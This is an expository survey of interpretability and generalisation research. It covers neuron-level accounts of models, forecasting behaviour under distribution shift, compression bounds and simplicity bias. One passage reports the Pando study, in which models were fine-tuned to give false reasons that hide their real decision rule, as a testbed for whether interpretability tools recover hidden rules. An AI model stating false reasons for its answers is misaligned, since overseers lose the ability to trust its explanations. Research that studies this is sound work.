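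In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. Cammarata looked at the positive and negative values of each neuron separately in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and estimated that about 90% of these have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Mixtures that look arbitrary often developed gradually. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata admits that the 90% figure is imprecise, because it depends on what counts as one job and how weak a response must be to be ignored.

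In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) intervened on a larger Qwen model that divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each word. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the values in those groups raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also tested written descriptions of neurons by removing a neuron and putting back values that a language model had guessed from the description. For strong responses, the guesses undid 73% of the recoverable damage. Predictions based on the descriptions were also 95% accurate about whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text, an easier test that even the faulty description "days of the week" could pass.

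Even a small share of a model's neurons can be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the forum author inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per word if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is far too many to list in an account of how the model chose one word. But not all of those neurons necessarily matter for a particular question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons divide up a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits.

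Part of the disagreement is about whether to name a neuron for what activates it or for what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, name neurons for what they do. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the output towards "John" (the program is called John the Ripper), so it has a single effect even though the topics seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In a companion piece on safety applications, they report that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

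These results make neurons reasonable parts to name in an account, and they remove the need to train a substitute that might introduce its own errors. But the account must still explain how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, even though most of the neurons involved had something to do with that fact. In the card-shuffling networks, two teams had described single neurons correctly but missed how they worked together.

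## Do internal mechanisms predict behaviour on new inputs?

An account of a network can pass swap and ablation tests on one kind of input and still be wrong about another kind. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a model that translates English into Spanish. "The doctor" has no gender in English, so the model must choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose that in the researchers' examples every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron pushes the model towards the masculine "el" only in the sentences about these men. The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model assumes doctors are men, or it might detect men, which would be harmless. Switching it off has the same effect on these examples in both cases. To tell which it detects, the researchers need sentences about female doctors or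 about men with other jobs.

Biderman and colleagues therefore want interpretations to predict how a model will behave, including when it will fail, under distribution shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the competing shortcuts. Researchers have tried this with small networks that read brackets, a general-purpose language model, and models with planted rules.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

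Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. A counting rule accepts the string if

$$o(n) = c(n)$$

A nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened:

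$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

The two rules give different results for the string `())(`. It has two brackets of each kind, so the counting rule accepts it. But its first three symbols include one opening bracket and two closing brackets, so the nesting rule rejects it.

Half the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `()))`. All the networks labelled at least 99% of new strings of these kinds correctly, so their scores didn't show which rule they had learned. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. A network that only compares the counts accepts all of these strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them all.

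Sixty-six networks accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 accepted the strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. These 18 can't have been using that rule on the familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. No test on familiar strings would have revealed this difference in behaviour.

### Reading the rule from attention

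Li and colleagues used only a network's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. Each network outputs its answer at a marker that ends the string, where each attention head divides its attention among the brackets. A position is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by then. Some heads gave every violation in a string more attention than every other position, or gave every violation less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Invalid training strings such as `()))` contain violations, so the pattern can appear without any string on which the rules give different answers.

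They predicted that a network with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the badly nested strings. About a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, so the prediction missed them.

Forecasting from a network's internals would be less impressive if someone could forecast as well without looking inside. Li and colleagues checked this using AUC-ROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a forecaster gives two nesting networks, the positive cases, scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and gives two other networks 0.7 and 0.2. The nesting network scores higher in three of the four pairs that contain one of each kind, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

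| Forecast based on | AUC-ROC, familiar training settings | AUC-ROC, unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers and heads, weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the forecaster had been trained on other networks with the same settings, the settings alone gave a better forecast than the heads. When Li and colleagues held out every network with a particular depth and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small during training), the settings were nearly useless and the heads still worked fairly well, so the heads contain information that the settings don't. But the general statistics, such as the largest share of attention that any symbol gets, did slightly better than the heads without using the idea of a violation. The forecast may therefore depend less on the researchers' interpretation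 than it first seems.

### Heads that oppose the rule they forecast

Li and colleagues next made every head in a network spread its attention evenly. If a network applies the nesting rule by tracking violations, this change should make it accept more badly nested strings.

The effect depended on the kind of head. Some heads always attend more to violations, and flattening attention did make networks with these heads accept more badly nested strings. Others, called sign-matching heads, attend to violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Flattening attention made networks with these heads reject more badly nested strings. Both kinds of head were about equally good predictors that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though the sign-matching heads made networks follow it less. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching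 heads are side effects of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. If they are side effects, their presence predicts that a network follows the rule but does not cause it to.

The reversal appeared when Li and colleagues sorted heads by what they did on the *badly nested* strings, but the forecast used heads sorted by what they did on *familiar* strings. A quarter of the sign-matching heads behaved differently on the two sets of strings. With heads sorted on familiar strings, flattening attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds of head, as one would expect if they supported it. So a head can accompany a rule and still work against it, but this doesn't seem to be typical of the heads used in the forecast.

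A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" if it moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" if it moves the main clause's auxiliary. In the training sentences, the main clause's auxiliary always came first, so both rules fit them.

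Here the sign was a head in the first three layers that gave the main clause's auxiliary more than 20% of its attention on most familiar sentences. Fifty-nine networks had such a head, and the reported success rates imply that about 45 of them followed the grammatical rule, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The sign is useful, but only modestly, because two thirds of all the networks followed that rule anyway. It is also unclear why it works, because a head that attends to the *first* auxiliary would behave the same way on familiar sentences.

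Ablating these heads changed the networks' grammatical accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The heads may not contribute to the task, or other heads may take over, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2. Li and colleagues treat an ablation with little effect as weak evidence against a mechanism. Flattening attention in the bracket networks reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% but had substantial effects on badly nested strings.

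Running a bracket network on `())(` shows which rule it follows. Predicting behaviour from internal mechanisms would be more valuable where nobody has thought of inputs that distinguish the rules. But Li and colleagues knew both rules before they started, so they knew which attention patterns to look for.

### Will this answer be right?

Running a language model shows what it answers, but not whether the answer is right. Huang and colleagues, whose formula for swapping a subspace appears above, tried to use the mechanism inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights, to predict whether its answers were right. They used five tasks: completing sentences with the right name, judging whether a price lies in a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction. For each task, they changed the inputs in two ways, such as adding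 typos or translating the question, that made the model less accurate without changing how to solve the task. Half the answers in each test set were right.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to check whether the model has computed the right intermediate variable on a new input. In the names task, one variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the answer to a new sentence is the second name. The method runs the model on a familiar sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but takes the part that carries the variable from the run on the new sentence. The model would normally answer "Mary", the first name. If the variable has properly registered "second", it should now answer "John". The method repeats this with k familiar sentences, and the score is

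$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{swaps with the expected answer}}{k}$$

A high score means that the variable controls the answer regardless of the sentence's other details, so the method predicts that the model got the new sentence right. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variable properly or reached its answer in some other way. The method works without knowing the right answer to the new sentence, because the variable's expected value can come from the model's own answer.

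Value probing takes less computation because it needs no swaps once researchers have located the variable. They train a simple classifier on familiar sentences to read "first" or "second" from the part of the model that carries the variable. On a new sentence, the forecast is the classifier's confidence in the more likely value. This confidence is low if the model's internal values fall near the border between "first" and "second".

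Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to the words of its answer. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal values, regardless of what those values do. The table shows one shift for each task, and its last three columns give AUC-ROC.

| Task and shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
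|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | **0.86** |
| Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | **1.00** |
| Facts, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | **0.93** |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | **0.81** |
| Instruction, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | **0.77** |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best forecasts for eight of the ten shifts, with an average AUC-ROC 13.84% higher than earlier methods. Value probing was usually worse. Knowing the mechanism made less difference on familiar inputs, where value probing beat counterfactual simulation on prices (0.96 to 0.91) and the model's confidence beat it on exam questions (0.81 to 0.79). Exam questions on law and algebra have little in common except their multiple-choice format, so the account of how the model answers them was very incomplete.

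A part can also pass the swap tests but poorly predict whether the model's answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found such parts in earlier layers and think the model computes their values easily whether or not its final answer is right. For instance, it might represent a price correctly and then compare it incorrectly.

The method also depends on the model using the same mechanism for the new inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits on different versions of the same task. Each version's circuit also worked on the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs. If a model has a second mechanism that works equally well, counterfactual simulation could give a correct answer a low score.

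### Comparing networks and comparing inputs

Li and colleagues found that attention heads that oppose a rule can be used to predict it as well as heads that support it. Huang and colleagues found that the best predictions come from the parts of a network that cause its answer. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of prediction.

Li and colleagues compared many networks. The same training process can produce both a rule and a head that has no effect on the output. The head's presence then identifies networks that follow the rule, even though removing it changes nothing. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to one network. A part with no effect is present for every input, so its presence can't show which answers are right. Its values may differ between right and wrong answers on familiar inputs, but nothing ensures that they will still differ on new kinds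 of input. The values of a part that produces the answer are more likely to remain informative.

The interventions also differed, since flattening every head at once disturbs the network much more than swapping one variable does. Li and colleagues wanted a forecast that worked, whether or not it described the true mechanism, so a head that opposed the rule was not a problem for them.

### What could someone predict without looking inside?

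A forecast made with an interpretability tool may be accurate only because the network's outputs already contained enough information to make it. To rule this out, researchers can compare the forecast with the **black-box baseline**, the best prediction anyone could make from the network's inputs and outputs alone. The baseline includes what can be learned by asking the model why it answered as it did, since its explanations are also outputs.

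Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed an experiment around this comparison. They took 720 copies of Gemma 2, a trained language model with two billion weights, and fine-tuned (further trained) each one to answer yes or no according to a secret rule that used between one and four of ten labelled facts. For example, a model deciding whether to buy a car might say yes if the car is red and has more than 200 horsepower, and ignore the other eight facts. A third of the models also learned to state their real reasons, a third to state false reasons based on irrelevant facts, and a third to give no reasons.

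The predictor was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 saw ten cases with the fine-tuned model's answers and wrote down what it thought the rule was, and GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other cases. In some versions GPT-5.1 also saw the output of one tool on the same ten cases. To get a model's stated reasons, Zhong and colleagues began its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue. The percentages of correct predictions were:

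| Information besides the ten answers | Models with no reasons | Models with true reasons | Models with false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | **81.8** | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | **79.7** | 79.4 | **78.7** |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

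When the models gave true reasons, reading those reasons helped prediction more than any tool did. False reasons made the predictions slightly worse than having no reasons. Where reasons were missing or false, the two gradient methods added about three to five points and the other tools added almost nothing. The margins of error are around two points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The gradient here measures how much the gap between "yes" and "no" would change if the model's representation of a fact changed slightly. Relevance patching refines this idea, so both measure how much each fact matters to the decision. Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that several tools gave to five facts in 80 car-buying models. Whether the rule used a fact explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% in the plain gradient's, but about 2% or less in scores based on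 sparse autoencoders. A feature for "colour" can be active because the text mentions a colour, even if the rule doesn't use it. The autoencoders also came from a public collection made before anyone planted the rules, so their features could not have adapted to them. This analysis doesn't include circuit tracing, so the reason for its failure is less clear.

The predictor needed to know the exact thresholds as well as which facts mattered. For rules with four facts, every method was right between 57% and 61% of the time, while always giving the more common answer could be right up to 60% of the time. Relevance patching still helped GPT-5.1 name the right facts. On a scale that penalises both missing and wrongly included facts, GPT-5.1 scored 57 out of 100 for these rules with relevance patching, compared with 34 without a tool.

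Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that predicts better than GPT-5.1 from the same ten answers, without looking inside the model. It samples rules of the right form, keeps those that fit the answers, and takes a vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, close to the plain gradient or better. For models with false reasons, relevance patching was only 0.2 points ahead of it. The program was given the form of the rules, which an investigator of an ordinary model wouldn't have. Even so, much of the gradient methods' advantage seems to have come from comparing them with GPT-5.1, which made poor use of its ten examples.

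Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the examples, V the stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets as well as X, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The quantity I measures how much information the tool adds about the answer, beyond what the examples, the reasons and the new case already provide. If the tool adds none, it doesn't help a perfect predictor. It might still help an imperfect one by making information already in the examples easier to use.

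The baselines in the other two experiments were less demanding. Li and colleagues compared attention with the training settings, and Huang and colleagues compared mechanisms with the model's confidence, a reasonable black-box baseline for predicting correctness. Neither tested a capable predictor given the same examples but no internal information.

### Do shared circuits forecast success?

Two studies from September 2026 predict whether a network will succeed when its inputs change by checking whether it uses the same circuit before and after the change. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on sums written in digits and in words. The median model solved 87% of the sums in digits, 36% of those in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. The study identified the 1%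 of units in each model that contributed most to sums in digits. Models that used more of these units for English words solved more of the English sums (correlation 0.75). The correlation was weaker for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian.

The units also helped predict which individual sums a model would get right, although they were better for predicting failure than success. If a sum written in words barely activated them, the model almost always failed, but if it activated them strongly, the model could still fail.

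But it did no better than a black-box measure. For Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many words. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness each measure accounted for.

| Sums in words | Use of the digit circuit | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
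| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The circuit provided some information beyond entropy in all three languages, and it matched or beat probes that needed thousands of labelled examples. But de Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why it works and don't know what the shared units compute.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers by how accurate they would be on pictures in a new style. For each class of object, such as dogs, they extracted the circuit the classifier uses in two styles. If S_ij is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in the other, and there are c classes, the score is

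$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}$$

The score is high if the dog circuit stays much the same across styles and differs from the circuits for other classes. Its ranking of the classifiers correlated at 0.88 with their ranking by real accuracy, compared with 0.58 for the best of three methods that compare the networks' internal values directly. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the score gives the right ranking with enough sampled styles, but the proof assumes that more accurate classifiers have higher scores, which only experiments can show. The 48 classifiers came from four architectures and four training methods. In the bracket networks, facts of that kind gave a better forecast than the heads did, so it would be useful to know how well architecture and training method rank these classifiers.

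### Building an illusion from an account

All these forecasts rely on statistics over many networks or inputs. Researchers can also use an account of a mechanism to choose a single input that should fool the model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found such an input for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Gurnee and colleagues studied how a language model predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. In one passage the lines hold about 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. The word "tin" would fit. The model receives numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, so it has to work out the length of a line. In their account, certain attention heads attend to the previous line break, which lets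 the model count the characters since then. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines, and the model then checks whether the next word fits in the space left.

Gurnee and colleagues examined the counting heads in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, where "@@" marks the start of a section, some of the heads attended to "@@" instead of the line break. This suggested that "@@" might also disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning. To test this, they put "@@" into the passage about aluminium without changing the length of the line. The model had originally given the new line a probability of 0.79. With "@@" added, the heads divided their attention between it and the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line as it should.

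To test whether any odd pair of characters would have the same effect, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 pairs in the same places. With most of them, the model's top prediction was still a new line. The few that seriously disrupted this prediction came mostly from computer code, and pairs that distracted the counting heads more also tended to disrupt it more. This is good evidence for this part of the account, because the researchers found a failure in prose by looking at how the heads behave in code. Inserting characters also disrupted the model's answers when they asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

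Still, someone who knew nothing about the heads could have found the failure by trying the same 180 pairs. Understanding the heads saved some searching and explained why those pairs work. It would have a bigger advantage over blind search if the harmful input were longer, since the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length.

### Olympiad problems as a test

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a public contest on much harder material. Entrants get a competition mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle, and must forecast whether the model will still be right after the change. The organisers can check the forecasts because mathematicians have written a general solution for each problem, which a program can use to generate any number of variants.

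The AIMO Interpretability Challenge closed to entries in October 2026, and its workshop is scheduled for 11 December. Entrants may use a model's weights, internal values or output probabilities, so a method that uses only output probabilities could win. In trials with one eight-billion-weight model, a probe of its internal values predicted 58% of cases correctly, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned predicted 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were wide, at 7.5 and 10 points respectively.

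## Why does a trained network work on data it has not seen?

Training lowers the loss only on the training examples, so a network could memorise every label and still be useless on new inputs. The usual explanation for why this doesn't happen used to be limited capacity. A model that can't fit arbitrary labels can fit the real ones only by learning a genuine pattern. But an experiment published in 2016 showed that ordinary image networks can fit arbitrary labels.

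### Fitting random labels

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on the real labels and then on labels picked at random, so that a frog might be labelled a truck. They kept the images, architectures and training settings the same.

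| Network | Weights | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

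Random labels have no relation to the images, so the test accuracy is about 10%, the same as guessing. The networks still memorised nearly all 50,000 training labels, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

Training on random labels succeeded, so these architectures can fit more than genuine patterns. The network that gets 86% of new images right and the one that gets 10% have the same architecture, number of weights and learning rule, so these alone can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden ReLU layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, where each image is 3,072 numbers, that is 103,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table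 has.

Another possible explanation was regularisation, which means measures that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, such as weight decay or adding randomly cropped copies of the images. The runs in the table used neither. Adding both raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so regularisation helps, but the network reaches most of that accuracy without it.

### Counting descriptions instead of weights

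A classical argument gives a guarantee about new data. Suppose we choose a model before seeing any data. Its training error, the share of training examples it gets wrong, is then a sample average. By a standard inequality, the chance that its error on new examples exceeds its training error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of training examples.

Training, however, picks the model after seeing the data, and among many candidates a few will look good by luck. If B bits are enough to write down any candidate, there are at most 2^B of them, and the chance that even one is misleading is at most 2^B times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

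$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound applies only when the new examples come from the same source as the training examples, so it does not cover distribution shift. We also have to choose the code for describing models before training. Otherwise we could assign a one-bit description to whichever network came out of training.

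With n = 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a million weights of 32 bits each make B = 32 million, and the bound on the gap is about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is useless. If someone can compress the trained network to 10,000 bits, the bound falls to about 0.26. A compressed network that gets every training image right would, with 95% confidence, get at most 26% of new images wrong. The bound is below 1 only when B is under about 144,000, or 2.9 bits per training image.

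The random labels are a good check on this formula. A random choice among ten classes contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so describing a network that reproduces all 50,000 labels takes at least about 166,000 bits. The bound is then at least 1.07, which guarantees nothing, as it should be for a network that fails on 90% of new images. The number of bits needed to describe the two networks can therefore distinguish them, even though the number of weights doesn't.

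### Bounds that rule something out

Andrew Gordon Wilson bases much of his case in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) on bounds of this kind. His recipe for computing one is to train a network by any method, measure its training error and compressed file size, and put both into the formula. He cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that, with at least 95% confidence, a network with millions of weights gets at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 images wrong.

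Many of these results use PAC-Bayes, a method that bounds the average error of a collection of similar networks. Specifying the collection takes fewer bits than specifying one network in it exactly, so the bound is tighter. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this method to obtain a non-vacuous bound, meaning one that rules out at least some error rates, for a network trained on MNIST. Their bound was vacuous when the labels were noisy, as the argument about random labels would suggest.

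Proving generalization bounds for language models took extra work, because their loss has no upper limit and the words in a text are not independent examples. Wilson reports non-vacuous bounds, meaning bounds better than the trivial one, for language models with billions of weights, and says that some recent bounds get tighter as models grow. But a non-vacuous bound can still be far from the model's real performance.

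A held-out test can measure how well a network does without a compression bound. The same formula applies to the test, with B = 0 because the network was fixed before anyone looked at the test images. For 10,000 images, the real error is then at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. A compression bound is still interesting because it uses only the training data and a property of the network, so it might explain why the network does well.

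The compression bound is loose for networks that fit noise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that if labels are wrong at some fixed rate, no model can have a test error below that rate. If a network fits its training data perfectly, the gap between its training and test error is therefore at least that large, however much data it gets. Suppose 10% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong at random, in both the training and test sets. Memorising the wrong labels takes at least 0.79 bits per training image, so the compression bound on the network's test error can't fall below 52%, even if the real error is close to 10%.

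### A preference for simple functions

The bound also does not explain why training produces a compressible network, when so many settings of the weights fit the training data. The most popular answer is that architecture and gradient descent together favour simple functions.

Gradient descent can favor one solution over others that fit the training data equally well, even though nobody programmed it to. For example, a model with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the right output 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit this example perfectly. But the gradient is always a multiple of the input, so gradient descent starting from (0, 0) can move only along the direction (1, 2), and it ends at the weights (1, 2). Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a general property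 of linear models. For the new input (1, 0), the three settings give 5, 3 and 1, so the trained model outputs 1, although the training example doesn't show that 1 is right.

Theorists describe the preference in different ways. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote Mikhail Belkin, who calls choosing the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Peter Bartlett and two co-authors analysed cases in which the trained function splits into a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise at individual examples but does little harm to predictions elsewhere. Chris Mingard and colleagues, like Wilson, measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function.

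Wilson argues that none of this is special to neural networks, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization". His example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. When the points lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits them with a straight line because higher powers are penalised more, yet it can also bend enough to fit pure noise. So a model that can memorise anything may still not do so when the data has a simple pattern. Wilson calls favouring some functions without ruling any out a soft inductive bias. A kernel method called a Gaussian process also reproduced the CIFAR-10 results with partly random labels.

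He explains double descent in a similar way. As a model grows, its test error often falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit all its training data, and then falls again. Near that threshold, there are few ways to fit the data perfectly. A larger model has many more, so a preference for simple fits can affect which one is chosen.

Researchers disagree about how much of the preference comes from gradient descent. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until a set happened to fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This suggests that most weights that fit the training data also generalise well, and that gradient descent is mainly a fast way to find them. Each added training example makes a lucky fit rarer, so such experiments have to be small and are weaker evidence about large networks. The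 effect of architecture is easier to see. In the table above, Inception and the plain network with three hidden layers have similar numbers of weights and both fit the real labels perfectly, but their test accuracies are 86% and 52%.

Wilson says it is still unclear why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased toward compressible solutions, and why neural networks learn useful representations of complicated data so efficiently.

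### Why should simple functions be right?

Sterkenburg and colleagues think the appeal to simplicity leaves a gap. The classical theorems depend on how flexible a *set* of candidate models is, not on whether its members are simple. A small set of bizarre functions would get the same guarantee as an equally small set of simple ones. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but as a set they can fit arbitrarily large amounts of random labelling. Whether a single function is simple also depends on the code used to describe it, because a function with a short description in one code may have a long one in another.

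Wilson's bound applies to an individual network and is valid for any code chosen in advance. But it is useful only if some function that is short in that code fits the data, and for random labels none does. Whether one exists for photographs of frogs and trucks depends on the photographs and their labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore say that the compression bounds rely on an assumption about the problem. Wilson states this assumption explicitly when he says that natural data, like neural networks, tends towards low Kolmogorov complexity. The two sides disagree more about whether the bounds explain enough without an account of why the code suits the data than about the mathematics.

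One possible explanation is that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues associate this idea with *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) and find it too sweeping to explain much. Some of the simplicity may come from the people who collect, sort and label the data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue more narrowly that real photographs have particular statistical regularities, including correlations among groups of pixels and patterns that follow power laws, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them.

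If the match depends on the kind of data, a bias that helps with one kind should hurt with another. Teney and colleagues reported in 2025 that the simplicity bias of standard ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but a poor fit for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. Wilson cites evidence that even networks designed for images have a provably useful bias on tables. Both can be true, since a bias can be much better than none without being the best. But a general preference for simplicity isn't enough to determine which architecture to use for a new kind of data.

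### Forecasting which networks generalise

Theories of generalisation usually come with a measure, a number computed from the trained network that should be low when the gap between training and test error is small. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). For the main test, they chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10 to about the same training loss.

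Jiang and colleagues score a measure on pairs of networks by subtracting the share of pairs it ranks wrongly from the share it ranks correctly, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A measure can score well without explaining much. One that perfectly recorded a network's depth and otherwise guessed would score 0.362, because depth had a large effect on the generalization gap. They therefore also computed the score using only networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results over the seven settings, which lowers the depth measure's score to 0.11.

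| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound (how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm (size of the weights along all routes from input to output) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness (how easily small, proportionate changes to the weights spoil the fit) | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| The true gap, with random errors of about two percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

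Networks with more weights tended to generalise better, the opposite of what a theory based on capacity would suggest. The spectral measure, which comes from a proved bound, did worst, ranking about 23% of all pairs correctly. Sharpness ranked about 74% correctly. When one setting changed, sharpness did slightly better than the true generalisation gap with errors added.

A measure that predicts generalization well on average can still fail every time for some changes to a network. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued that a theory should therefore be judged by its worst case (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They compared 24 measures on pairs of networks that differed in one setting, training ten networks for each version and ignoring differences too small to separate from chance. Each measure had at least one change, such as adding a layer, for which it always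 predicted the wrong direction of effect on generalization.

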